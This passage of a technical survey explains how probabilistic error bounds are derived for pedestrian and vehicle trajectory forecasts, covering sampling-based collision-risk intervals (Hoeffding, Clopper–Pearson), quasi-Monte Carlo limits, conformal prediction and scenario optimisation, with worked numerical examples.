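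Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, replace the full distribution with a tube. They choose any predicted path $\hat x_0, \hat x_1, \dots$ and look for widths $K_0, K_1, \dots$ such that the model's random path $x_t$ probably stays within $K_t$ of it. Let $e_t$ be the distance between $x_t$ and $\hat x_t$. If the path is outside the tube at the next step, then either it was outside already, or some point inside the tube leads outside. In a slightly simplified form, their bound is

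$$P(e_{t+1} > K_{t+1}) \;\le\; P\Big(\sup_{x\,\text{in the tube at}\,t} \|\hat x_{t+1} - f(x)\| > K_{t+1}\Big) + P(e_t > K_t).$$

They bound the first term on the right using the Gaussian process's largest variance within the tube and how fast the function can change there. The program then picks the smallest $K_{t+1}$ that keeps the total below a chosen limit. If the starting position is certain and each step adds 0.5%, the total after ten steps is 5%.

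Polymenakos and colleagues state the guarantee for each time step separately, but the simplified sum gives a stronger guarantee that covers the whole path. If the starting position lies inside the tube and none of the listed failures occurs, the path is inside at every step. The 5% in the example therefore also bounds the probability that the path ever leaves the tube, which is the kind of guarantee a planner needs.

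The 5% here is a failure probability, $\delta$, that the model assigns to the future path, not a chance that the calculation is wrong. Running the program again returns the same tube, and the statement "the model's path stays in this tube with probability at least 95%" is true every time. A tube does not show how the probability is distributed inside it, as a density or a mixture would. Making the widths tight can also be slow, because in the worst case the time needed to search over the tube grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

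### Close to the model, not to people

The bounds from all these methods cover errors in the computation but not errors in the model. In their experiments, for example, Jacobs and colleagues assign the same prior probability to each direction field and to walking in a straight line. With nine fields, each route starts with a 10% chance, whether half of the people in the scene take it or one in a hundred. They also treat every speed up to the fastest in the recordings as equally likely, although most people walk and few run. The sensor readings partly correct these assumptions, but any remaining error would stay in the forecast even if it were computed exactly.

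Polymenakos and colleagues assume that the real motion is a sample from the Gaussian process, and so "we do not consider any possible model mismatch". This assumption may be nearly true for controlled systems such as water tanks and vehicles, because engineers can measure them and write equations that hold from one day to the next. No such equations exist for the motion of a person, who may stop unexpectedly, for example to answer a phone.

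Adams and colleagues allow for uncertain noise, which partly closes the gap between the model and real people. If $f$ is right about where people tend to go, and their departures from it follow a distribution within $\theta_\omega$ of the assumed noise, the final bound holds for real people too. But $\theta_\omega$ can't be calculated from the model. Adams and colleagues suggest estimating such distances from data. For pedestrians, the data would be recorded walks, and a different set of recordings would give a different $\theta_\omega$, sometimes one that is too small.

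## Why a sampled forecast has only a probabilistic error bound

A program can work through a fixed list of starting points only if the model supplies equations to apply to each one. Many recent forecasters are neural networks that return only example paths. To get a probability from such a network, a program draws many paths and counts, so the answer and its error bound both depend on which paths it drew. Jacobs and colleagues avoided sampling for this reason. Their objection is correct, but a program can make a false bound extremely unlikely with little extra computation, though making the estimate itself accurate takes much more.

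### Forecasters that produce only examples

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from recorded paths. To make a forecast, it starts from pure random noise and removes a little at a time until a path is left. A different random start gives a different path. The network therefore defines a distribution over paths, but it does not output the probability of any event. In *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026) call this uncertainty implicit and note that making it explicit usually takes repeated sampling. Other generative forecasters turn a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into a path. Bae, Park and Jeon (2022) point out in *Non-Probability Sampling Network for Stochastic Human Trajectory Prediction* that such models give varying results for the same data and settings.

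Every path requires a run of the network, so researchers keep the number small. Neumeier, Roßberg and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Model for Multimodal Highway Trajectory Prediction via DDIM Sampling*, cut the noise removal from 1,000 steps to 10 and then settled on nine paths per scene. They were estimating the average path. Five seconds ahead, the generated positions had a standard deviation of 4.06 m, and an error of 2.81 m in the average was acceptable. At 95% confidence, the usual formula gives

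$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.96 \times 4.06}{2.81}\right)^2,$$

which is just over 8, hence nine paths. But Neumeier and colleagues also estimate the probability of each manoeuvre by its share of the nine. Those shares come in steps of one ninth, so the smallest probability above zero that they can report is 11%.

Larger samples don't improve benchmark scores much either. In *TopoDiffuser* (2025), the gains level off after about eight paths. One of its scores is the error of the sampled path closest to the true one, which gives little information about rare outcomes such as collisions. *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* (2025) reports that estimating a collision probability accurately typically takes more than 1,000 samples.

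### One query, and then another

Take the car 30 m from the crossing again, at 10 m/s. This time the pedestrian is strolling along the pavement, and under the model the risk of keeping speed is exactly 1%. The program doesn't know that figure, so it estimates it:

1. It draws $n = 1{,}000$ paths independently from the model.
2. It checks whether each path meets the car's footprint at any time within the horizon, and counts the hits, $k$.
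3. It divides, which gives the estimate $\hat p = k/n$.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 sampled paths hit, so the estimate is 1%. On a second run with the same scene and model, 6 paths hit and the estimate is 0.6%. If the model's true hit probability is $p = 0.01$, the number of hits among $n = 1000$ paths follows a binomial distribution with mean $np = 10$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{np(1-p)} \approx 3.1$, and it lies between 4 and 17 in about 98% of runs. A planner that drives on whenever the estimate is below 1% would do so in 46% of runs.

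The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible draws is the true $p$. Bae and colleagues describe sampled forecasts as biased, but their derivation concerns a nonlinear function of an average. In their equations, the average itself has an expected error of zero.

Drawing more paths doesn't remove the error that comes from checking for overlap only at a list of instants, as programs usually do. *Fast Collision Probability Estimation Based on Finite-Dimensional Monte Carlo Method* (2020) distinguishes a collision at one of those instants from a collision anywhere along the continuous path. If the instants are too far apart, the program misses brief contacts. Adding instants increases the computing time, which is proportional to the number of paths multiplied by the number of instants.

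### The two-layer guarantee

The program can calculate an interval for the risk from its count. With a method explained below, 10 hits in 1,000 give an interval of 0.5% to 1.8%, and 6 hits give 0.2% to 1.3%. Both intervals contain the true risk of 1%. But 18 hits would give 1.1% to 2.8%, and 3 hits would give 0.06% to 0.87%. Both of these intervals miss the true risk, and the second understates it, which is the dangerous error. The limits are random variables because they depend on the draw.

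What a proof can deliver is a statement about the procedure. Write $U$ for the upper limit that it returns. The guarantee is

$$\Pr_{\text{samples}}(p \le U) \ge 1-\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the probability that the bound is false. If the planner requires $U \le \delta$ before it approves an action, it relies on a two-layer guarantee: with probability at least $1-\beta$ over the samples, the failure probability is at most $\delta$. Statisticians call such statements probably approximately correct, or PAC. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, also describe them as having two layers of probability. At the crossing, $\delta$ refers to where the pedestrian may walk, and $\beta$ refers to which paths the program may draw.

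Once the program has drawn its paths, the second layer no longer applies to the result. In the example, "the risk is at most 1.8%" is true, and "the risk is at most 0.87%" is false. Neither has a 95% probability of being true, because the model's risk and the limit are both fixed numbers. The 95% is the share of runs in which the procedure returns an interval that contains the risk. Assigning a 95% probability to this particular interval requires a prior distribution over possible risks. If every risk from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, 10 hits in 1,000 give a 95% interval of 0.55% to 1.83%. The numbers are almost the same, but this interval depends on the prior.

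Fixing the random seed makes the program return the same answer for the same scene every time, but the error bound is still only probabilistic. If the samples drawn with that seed are unrepresentative enough to make the bound false for a scene, the program returns the same false bound every time it runs on that scene.

Suppose the planner lets the car drive on only when $U \le \delta$. If the bound is true, the probability of a collision under the model is then at most $\delta$. The bound is false with probability at most $\beta$, so the overall probability that the car drives on and collides is at most $\delta + \beta$. With $\delta = 1\%$ and $\beta = 0.1\%$, the total is at most 1.1%.

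Two-layer guarantees also appear in methods that do not estimate a risk directly from samples. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, train a neural network on sampled trajectories until it satisfies the conditions for a safety proof on those trajectories. They then bound the probability that the proof fails on a new trajectory.

### Hoeffding's bound

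The simplest way to get an interval is Hoeffding's inequality of 1963, which limits how far the share of hits can stray from the true risk:

$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To see where it comes from, let $X_i$ be 1 if path $i$ hits and 0 if it misses. For any $s > 0$, the share is too high by $\varepsilon$ or more exactly when $e^{s\sum(X_i-p)}$ is at least $e^{sn\varepsilon}$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean $m$ reaches a level $a$ with probability at most $m/a$. The probability of an overestimate is therefore at most

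$$e^{-sn\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{s\sum(X_i-p)}\Big] = e^{-sn\varepsilon}\prod_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(X_i-p)}\big].$$

The last step replaces the expectation of a product with a product of expectations, which requires independent draws. Each factor is at most $e^{s^2/8}$ because $X_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The resulting bound, $e^{-sn\varepsilon + ns^2/8}$, is smallest at $s = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same bound holds for underestimates, and adding the two gives the factor of 2.

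Setting the right-hand side equal to $\beta$ gives the number of paths that suffices for an error of at most $\varepsilon$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 paths and $\beta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is 4.3 percentage points. Ten hits then give an estimate of 1% ± 4.3 points, so the risk could be as high as 5.3%. A planner with a limit of 1% can't use this bound to show that the risk is within the limit.

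The bound is this wide because it has to hold for every $p$, including 50%, where estimates fluctuate most. The standard deviation of an estimate from 1,000 paths is 1.6 percentage points when the true risk is 50%, but 0.3 when it is 1%.

### The exact interval

A sharper method uses the binomial distribution itself. The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, has as its upper limit the risk $p_U$ at which so few hits would be just improbable enough:

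$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j} = \frac{\beta}{2}.$$

The lower limit $p_L$ is the risk at which $k$ or more hits would have probability $\beta/2$. For 10 hits in 1,000 and $\beta = 0.05$, the limits are 0.48% and 1.83%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser upper limit of 5.3% for the same 1,000 paths.

The true risk $p$ exceeds the upper limit $p_U$ only when the count $k$ is so low that, at risk $p$, the probability of $k$ or fewer hits is below $\beta/2$. Counts that low occur in at most a fraction $\beta/2$ of runs. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so the interval misses $p$ with probability at most $\beta$, without any approximation. It usually misses less often than that because counts are whole numbers. With a true risk of 1% and 1,000 paths, the interval misses only if there are 3 or fewer hits or at least 18, which happens in 2.4% of runs.

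The textbook interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, has no such proof for a finite number of paths. With 10 hits in 1,000 paths, it runs from 0.38% to 1.62%, which looks reasonable. With no hits, it shrinks to exactly zero, even though a run of 1,000 paths has no hits 37% of the time when the true risk is 0.1%. Collision risks are near 0, and Vasileva and Zuliani (2018) warn in *Full version*, a comparison of methods for estimating such probabilities, that many intervals have poor coverage near 0 and 1.

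A planner needs only the upper limit, so it can assign all of $\beta$ to that side. For 10 hits, this lowers the limit from 1.83% to about 1.7%. Dietrich and colleagues use this one-sided form, which they call binomial tail inversion, to test a computed region against fresh samples.

### When no path hits

On most roads at most moments, no sampled path meets the car. If the true risk is $p$, the probability of $n$ misses in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to $\beta$ gives the one-sided upper limit

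$$U = 1 - \beta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{n}.$$

At $\beta = 0.05$, $\ln(1/\beta)$ is about 3, so the limit is about $3/n$. If a thousand sampled paths contain no hit, we can say with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.3%, though it may still be above zero.

The same formula gives the lowest risk that a program could ever certify with a given number of paths:

| Paths, none of which hits | Limit at β = 0.05 | Limit at β = 10⁻³ | Limit at β = 10⁻¹² |
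|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (Neumeier and colleagues) | 28% | 54% | 95% |
| 20 (Bae and colleagues) | 14% | 29% | 75% |
| 64 (Xue and colleagues) | 4.6% | 10% | 35% |
| 256 (Xue and colleagues) | 1.2% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.69% | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.069% | 0.28% |

A planner that requires a certified risk below 1% needs at least 299 sampled paths at $\beta = 0.05$. With 64, it would have to reject every action that needs such a certificate, even if no sampled path entered the road. Nine or 20 paths may describe very well where someone will probably go, but they give hardly any evidence that a dangerous path is rare. If the true risk is 10%, all nine paths miss the car in 39% of runs.

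### How serious is the randomness?

In Hoeffding's formula, $\beta$ appears inside a logarithm and $\varepsilon$ appears squared. A bound with $\beta = 10^{-3}$ and an error of at most one percentage point requires about 38,000 paths. Lowering $\beta$ to $10^{-12}$, which makes a false bound a billion times less likely, requires about 142,000 paths, or 3.7 times as many. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to a tenth of a percentage point multiplies the number of paths by 100, to 3.8 million at $\beta = 10^{-3}$.

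Whether a given $\beta$ is small enough depends on how often the program runs. At ten forecasts a second, $\beta = 10^{-3}$ allows one false bound every 100 seconds on average. With $\beta = 10^{-12}$, the average gap is about 3,000 years. A fleet of a million cars in continuous use would still produce a false bound about every 28 hours. Lowering $\beta$ further to $10^{-15}$ requires only a quarter more paths. These averages hold even when the failures are related. If the program reuses the same random numbers at every forecast, false bounds may come in runs, separated by longer gaps.

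A bound can also be false without a collision occurring. In the crossing example, the upper limit falls below the true risk of 1% when there are 3 or fewer hits, which happens in 1% of runs. In nearly three quarters of those runs, there are exactly 3 hits and the upper limit is 0.87%, so the planner underestimates the risk by only 0.13 percentage points.

So the randomness of the bound is a weak reason to reject sampling. A deterministic bound of 15 percentage points, like one from the repaired pedestrian theorem, is less useful than a bound of one point that is false once in $10^{12}$ runs. The number of paths required is a better reason. Drawing 142,000 paths from a simple equation of motion may be practical, but drawing them from a diffusion model for every pedestrian, several times a second, is much harder. Importance sampling partly remedies this by drawing dangerous paths more often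 and correcting the estimate accordingly. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (2016) reports a tight interval around a collision probability of 0.4% in under two seconds.

Xue and colleagues ran into the time limit with a robot arm working next to a moving person. They could draw at most 64 paths and still have a fresh forecast in every control cycle. The arm hit the person in 8 of 30 trials with 64 paths and in 10 of 30 with 128. They attribute the difference to slower updates, which may be right. But the exact 95% intervals for the collision rates are 12% to 46% and 17% to 53%, so these trials don't establish which number of paths is safer.

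Xue and colleagues' own method generates a few likely paths instead of many draws. A second, small network estimates how sharply the model's probability falls away around each path, and the method uses this to form a Gaussian tube around it. A forecast takes 12.87 milliseconds, and the arm hit the person in 3 of 30 trials. The method avoids sampling error because it doesn't draw a large sample, but the tubes rest on an approximation that is best justified near a peak of the model's distribution. Xue and colleagues tune the tubes on held-out data and test them. They don't prove a bound on the distance between the tubes and the model's distribution, so the method lacks even the occasionally false bound that sampling provides.

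### What breaks the guarantee

All the bounds above assume that the number of paths is fixed before sampling starts. A program could save time by stopping as soon as the result looks good. Suppose the planner needs to show that the risk is below 1% with $\beta = 0.05$. That takes 299 paths with no hits, 473 with at most one, 628 with at most two, or 773 with at most three. The program checks the hit count at each of these four sample sizes and stops the first time it is low enough.

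Each check is sound on its own. If the true risk is exactly 1%, a program that checked only once, after 299 paths or after 773, would wrongly approve the action in just under 5% of runs. But a program that checks all four times has four chances to be wrong, and wrongly approves the action in about 11% of runs. If it could keep drawing paths and checking forever, it would almost certainly return a false bound eventually, though that might take an enormous number of paths.

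Dietrich and colleagues found a related mistake in published work, where researchers had set the error level of a guarantee from the number of violations they observed, although the level has to be fixed beforehand. Dietrich and colleagues repair the argument with a union bound, because the probability that at least one of several statements is false is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. With $K$ samples there are $K+1$ possible violation counts, so they allow each count a failure probability of $\beta/(K+1)$, which loosens the bound moderately. In their test on a chaotic oscillator with 1,500 samples and $\beta = 10^{-9}$, the bound on the probability of leaving the computed region rose on average from 2.3% to 2.8%. With 15,000 samples, it rose from 0.73% to 0.84%.

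The same repair works for early stopping. With four planned checks, the program uses $\beta/4$ at each, so the first check requires 437 paths without a hit instead of 299.

Dependent samples are a more serious problem and are harder to notice. Suppose a forecaster first picks an intention at random, such as "walk on" or "cross", and then draws ten paths for that intention. Repeating this 100 times gives 1,000 paths but only 100 independent choices of intention. If "cross" has a probability of 1% and always leads to a hit, 37% of runs will contain no hits. With 1,000 independent paths, that would happen about once in 23,000 runs. In that 37% of runs, the formula for 1,000 independent paths would certify a risk below 0.3%, although the true risk is 1%.

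The paths must also be sampled from the model's own distribution. Bae and colleagues train a small network to choose 20 latent vectors instead of drawing them at random, so that the paths include unlikely turns as well as the obvious route. This improved accuracy on standard benchmarks by up to 60%, but the share of paths that make a given turn no longer estimates the probability of that turn. If one of the 20 always turns towards a shop, counting gives 5%, whether the model's probability of that turn is 5% or 0.1%.

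### Evenly spread points instead of random ones

Random points leave gaps and clusters. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods replace them with a fixed set that covers the space evenly, which makes the error bounds deterministic again. In these methods, the model is a function $f$ of latent numbers between 0 and 1, with $f = 1$ if the resulting path hits the car and $f = 0$ if it misses. The risk is the volume of the region where $f = 1$.

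This works well with a single latent number. Suppose the number sets the pedestrian's speed, and the path hits the car whenever it is above 0.99. If 1,000 points are placed at 0.0005, 0.0015, 0.0025 and so on, ten of them lie above 0.99, so the estimate is 1%. For any threshold, the error is at most $1/(2n)$, or 0.05 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 4.3 points for the same number of randomly sampled paths, and that bound can fail.

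The general result is the Koksma–Hlawka inequality,

$$|\text{error}| \le V(f)\,D^*,$$

where $D^*$, the star discrepancy, measures how unevenly the points are spread, and $V(f)$, the Hardy–Krause variation, measures how much $f$ rises and falls. In the speed example, $f$ jumps once from 0 to 1, so $V(f) = 1$, and $D^* = 1/(2n)$.

If a second latent number sets the walking direction, the paths that hit the car correspond to a patch of the unit square. The edge of this patch will normally be slanted or curved, because a fast walker can reach the car from directions in which a slow one cannot. According to *On Koksma-Hlawka inequality* (2011), the variation for a convex polyhedron is finite only if the polyhedron is a box with sides parallel to the axes. For any other convex polyhedron, the inequality gives an infinite error bound. The estimate may still be very accurate, but the inequality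 can't prove it. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) calls the plain method unattractive for functions with only two values, and "hit or miss" is such a function.

Smoother quantities, such as an average distance, can have a finite variation, but it still has to be calculated. *Multilevel randomized quasi-Monte Carlo estimator for nested integration* (2024) notes that practical estimates of it are hard to obtain, whereas ordinary sampling needs only a variance, which can be estimated from the sample. There is also generally little room to tighten the bound, since *Quasi-Monte Carlo Beyond Hardy-Krause* (2024) notes that for any set of points, some function makes the error as large as the inequality allows.

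The number of latent dimensions is a further problem. In $s$ dimensions, the error of a good point set shrinks roughly like $(\ln n)^s/n$. A diffusion model that forecasts twelve positions starts from 24 random numbers, so $s = 24$. The expression then grows until $n$ reaches about 26 billion, so it gives no useful bound at any practical number of paths. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on the dimension, so it requires the same 38,000 paths for a model with one latent number as for a model with thousands. It also requires no knowledge of how the model works.

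Some programs combine the two approaches by shifting or scrambling the even set at random, calculating an estimate, and repeating this with fresh randomness to see how much the estimates vary. Bae and colleagues used scrambled points in existing pedestrian forecasters and got better accuracy with the same number of paths, 20. But the scrambling makes the error bound random again, and most known confidence intervals for such methods are valid only in the limit of many repetitions. Hoeffding's inequality holds even for a few repetitions, but each repetition counts as a single sample, however many points it contains. With ten repetitions and $\beta = 0.05$, it gives an error bound of 43 percentage points.

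## Bounds calibrated on recorded trajectories

A larger sample brings a program's answer closer to its model's distribution, but the model may still predict people's movements incorrectly. Bounding that error requires comparing forecasts with what people did. Split conformal prediction does this with a calibration set of recorded trajectories that were not used to train the forecaster. The resulting bound accounts for every error that shows up in the recordings, whether it came from the sensors, the model or the computation. The bound is also random, because it depends on which trajectories were recorded.

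### From past errors to a region

Suppose an engineer has recordings of 199 pedestrians near crossings. She wants a region that contains the next pedestrian's position, 3 seconds ahead, with a probability of at least 95%. Here $K = 199$ and $\delta = 5\%$. She takes four steps:

1. She runs the forecaster on the opening part of each recording to get a predicted position.
2. She scores each recording by the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
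3. She sorts the scores and takes the $p$-th smallest, where $p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. In this case $p = 200 \times 0.95 = 190$.
4. For a new pedestrian, she draws a circle around the predicted position, with that score as its radius.

If the 190th smallest error is 1.4 m, every new pedestrian gets a circle with a radius of 1.4 m. The coverage guarantee is the same whether the forecaster is a neural network or a crude rule of thumb, but a worse forecaster produces a larger circle.

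Split conformal prediction divides the recordings between training and calibration. Full conformal prediction doesn't need this division, but it has to retrain the forecaster for every candidate position, so Lindemann and colleagues use only the split version.

With a density forecast, the engineer can score each recording by how low the density was at the true position, rather than by a distance. The region then consists of all positions where the density is above some threshold. If a pedestrian may either stay on the pavement or cross, this region can have two separate patches. A circle around the average predicted position, which can be in the middle of the road, must be large enough to reach both sides.

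### The rank argument

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint distribution. Let $R_1, \dots, R_K$ be the calibration scores, $R_0$ the new pedestrian's unknown score, and $C$ the $p$-th smallest calibration score. Suppose no two scores are equal.

Now sort all $K+1$ scores together. Under exchangeability, $R_0$ is equally likely to land in each of the $K+1$ places. The new pedestrian is inside the region if $R_0 \le C$, which is true exactly when fewer than $p$ calibration scores lie below $R_0$. In other words, $R_0$ has to land in one of the first $p$ places. Therefore

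$$\mathrm{Prob}(R_0 \le C) = \frac{p}{K+1} \ge 1-\delta.$$

With 199 recordings, the probability is 190/200, or exactly 95%. For other values of $K$, rounding up adds less than $1/(K+1)$ to the probability. Equal scores can only raise it.

The region is finite only if $p \le K$, which requires $K \ge (1-\delta)/\delta$, or at least 19 recordings at $\delta = 5\%$. With 19 recordings, the radius is the largest recorded error. With 18, $p = 19$ exceeds the number of scores, so the only region with a guarantee is the whole plane.

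Lindemann and colleagues checked the coverage by simulating a robot that locates two sites with noisy sensors. They repeated the experiment 500 times, with a fresh calibration set each time. At $\delta = 5\%$, the bound held in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of repetitions for calibration sets of size 100, 500 and 1,000. With 500 repetitions, chance alone produces deviations of about one percentage point, so these results agree with the theory.

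### One calibration set, used for years

The probability in the proof ranges over both the calibration recordings and the new pedestrian. But a manufacturer collects one calibration set and installs the resulting radius in every car. If the recorded people were unusually predictable, the radius might come out at 1.1 m instead of 1.4 m, and the cars would use that too-small radius for every pedestrian they meet. It would stay in use until someone recalibrates, whereas a forecaster that samples from a model ten times a second soon replaces an unlucky draw.

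For continuous scores, the spread of coverage between calibration sets follows a known law. Replace each score by the fraction of all pedestrians who have a smaller score. These fractions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the errors. The coverage of a region with radius $C$ is the fraction that belongs to $C$, so it is the $p$-th smallest of $K$ uniform random numbers. This quantity has a beta distribution:

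$$\text{coverage} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(K+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (K+1)\delta \rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, shows that when scores can be equal, the same distribution serves as a lower bound.

With 199 recordings, coverage follows a $\mathrm{Beta}(190, 10)$ distribution, with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Coverage is below 95% for 46% of calibration sets and below 92% for about one set in 26.

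| Calibration trajectories | Score that sets the radius | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 92% | Score needed for a two-layer guarantee (δ = β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19th smallest | 4.8 points | 21% | No recorded score is enough |
| 199 | 190th smallest | 1.5 points | 3.9% | 195th smallest |
| 1,999 | 1,900th smallest | 0.5 points | Below 0.001% | 1,916th smallest |

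### A slightly larger radius

The last column of the table replaces average coverage with a two-layer guarantee. With probability at least $1-\beta$ over the calibration recordings, the region contains at least $1-\delta$ of future pedestrians. To get this guarantee, the engineer only has to choose a larger score.

Let $c^*$ be the radius that a fraction $\delta$ of all pedestrians exceed. Suppose the engineer decides to leave $k$ of the $K$ recordings outside the region, so that $C$ is the $(K-k)$-th smallest score. Her radius is too small if $C < c^*$, which happens when at most $k$ recordings have errors of $c^*$ or more. The number of such recordings is binomial, so the condition is

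$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{K}{j}\delta^j(1-\delta)^{K-j} \le \beta.$$

This applies the binomial calculation that bounds a sampled risk to recorded people. Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) introduced this form of the guarantee for split conformal prediction. With 199 recordings and $\delta = 5\%$, the chance of four or fewer such errors is 2.7%, and the chance of five or fewer is 6.4%. For $\beta = 5\%$ she can therefore leave out at most four recordings, so she must use the 195th smallest score. She needs at least 59 recordings for $\beta = 5\%$ and at least 405 for $\beta = 10^{-9}$, and with either minimum the radius is the largest error.

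A simpler version uses Hoeffding's inequality. It replaces the level $1-\delta$ in the original recipe with

$$1-\delta+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2K}}.$$

This formula is easy to apply but requires more recordings than necessary when $\delta$ is small. At $\delta = 1\%$ and $\beta = 5\%$, it needs about 15,000 recordings to give a finite region, while the binomial condition needs 299. According to *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022), split conformal prediction was then the only distribution-free prediction method with a known finite-sample guarantee of this type.

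Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested Hoeffding's correction on a simulated car following another vehicle. How hard the vehicle in front will brake is uncertain, so their program calculates a bound on the braking from 10,000 simulated accelerations and limits the following car's acceleration accordingly. They required at least an 80% probability of staying safe over ten time steps, for at least 85% of calibration sets. They simulated 10,000 trials, each with its own calibration set. The 80% target was met in 52.23% of trials with the radius for average coverage and in 99.97% with the correction.

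A bound whose average coverage equals the target should give a result near 50%. However, the calibration set isn't the main reason trials differ. With 10,000 samples, the ten-step safety probability varies between calibration sets by only about 1.2 percentage points, whereas the share of safe intervals within a single ten-second trial varies by about 4 points. The correction also raises the braking bound much more than necessary, from 1.56 to 2.10 m/s² on average, which increases the ten-step safety probability to about 93%. The binomial condition would give a bound of about 1.64 m/s². Lee and colleagues assume that accelerations at successive hundredths of a second are independent, although real braking lasts longer than that.

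### Each step, or the whole path

A planner needs a region that covers the whole walk. Suppose the forecast has 20 time steps and the path may leave the region with a probability of at most 5%. One method calibrates a separate circle for each step and divides the 5% equally, allowing each circle a failure probability of 0.25%. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one circle fails is at most $20 \times 0.25\% = 5\%$. But calibrating a circle to a failure probability of 0.25% requires at least $0.9975/0.0025 = 399$ trajectories. With exactly 399, the radius at each step is the largest error recorded at that step, so a single tracking fault can determine the radius.

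In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) use the stepwise method to plan a robot's route through moving obstacles. For each place and time, they calculate the gap to the nearest predicted obstacle, then the share of calibration cases whose forecast error was smaller than that gap. They take that share as the confidence that the place is safe then, and use Boole's inequality to combine the confidences along the route. The share needs a small correction. If the gap exceeds every error in a calibration set of 19, the share is 100%, but the rank argument supports only 19/20, or 95%.

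The alternative is to give each calibration trajectory a single score for the whole path:

$$R = \max_{t}\; \frac{\|Y_t - \hat Y_t\|}{\sigma_t},$$

where $Y_t$ is the actual position at step $t$, $\hat Y_t$ the predicted one, and $\sigma_t$ the typical size of the error at that step. The engineer calibrates this score as before and draws a circle of radius $C\sigma_t$ at each step. If $R \le C$, the path is inside all 20 circles. A 95% guarantee for the whole path then requires only 19 trajectories, and with 399 the engineer can use the 380th smallest score instead of the largest.

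The division by $\sigma_t$ matters because forecasts get less accurate further ahead. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) takes the largest deviation between a robot's planned and actual paths over all steps, without dividing, and gets one radius for the entire route. For pedestrians, a single radius large enough for an error at 5 seconds would be far too large at half a second. The engineer has to estimate the $\sigma_t$ from separate data, such as the training set, because fitting them to the calibration errors would mean the calibration scores were no longer exchangeable with the new score.

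The whole-path score also gives smaller regions when errors at different steps tend to be large together. Suppose the error at each step is a two-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ in each direction. Separate circles, each with a 0.25% chance of being missed, need a radius of $3.46\sigma_t$. If each person's error is the same multiple of $\sigma_t$ at every step, the whole-path score needs a radius of only $2.45\sigma_t$, which halves the area of each circle. If the errors at different steps were independent, the two methods would give almost the same radius. Pedestrian errors are probably closer to the first case, because someone who turns off unexpectedly stays off the predicted route.

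Nineteen calibration trajectories are enough to give a finite region, but by the beta law there is a 13.5% chance that the region has less than 90% coverage.

### Testing a region without changing it

In the holdout method, the engineer first chooses a region, such as the 95% highest-density region of a forecast. She then applies it to fresh recordings, counts how many true paths leave it, and calculates an upper limit on the failure probability from the binomial distribution. If 6 of 199 pedestrians leave their regions, the limit at $\beta = 5\%$ is 5.9%. If 4 leave, the limit is just below 5%. This matches the conformal calculation, in which the engineer could leave out four recordings.

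Conformal prediction uses the recordings to set the size of the region for a failure probability the engineer has chosen, whereas the holdout method uses them to certify an upper limit on the failure probability of a fixed region. The holdout method therefore suits a region that is already good. If the limit is 5.9% and the requirement is 5%, the engineer has to enlarge the region and test it on new recordings, because she chose the enlargement after seeing the old ones.

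### Choosing a region or a plan from recorded paths

Scenario optimisation uses the same recordings, called scenarios, both to choose the region or plan and to certify it. For example, it finds the smallest ellipse that contains all $N$ recorded positions, or the optimal robot route among those that avoid all $N$ recorded walks.

The guarantee rests on an extension of the rank argument. Most recordings have no influence on the solution. Removing a position deep inside the ellipse leaves the ellipse unchanged, and only a few positions, known as the support, hold its edge in place. Now take $N+1$ recordings and set one aside. It can lie outside the ellipse fitted to the other $N$ only if it belongs to the support of the ellipse fitted to all $N+1$. If the support never has more than $n$ members, the chance of this is at most $n/(N+1)$. For convex problems, where a mixture of two allowed solutions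 is also allowed, the two-layer condition is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\binom{N}{j}\delta^j(1-\delta)^{N-j} \le \beta.$$

For a circle with a fixed centre, only the radius is free, so $n = 1$. The condition is then the same as the conformal condition for the largest recorded error.

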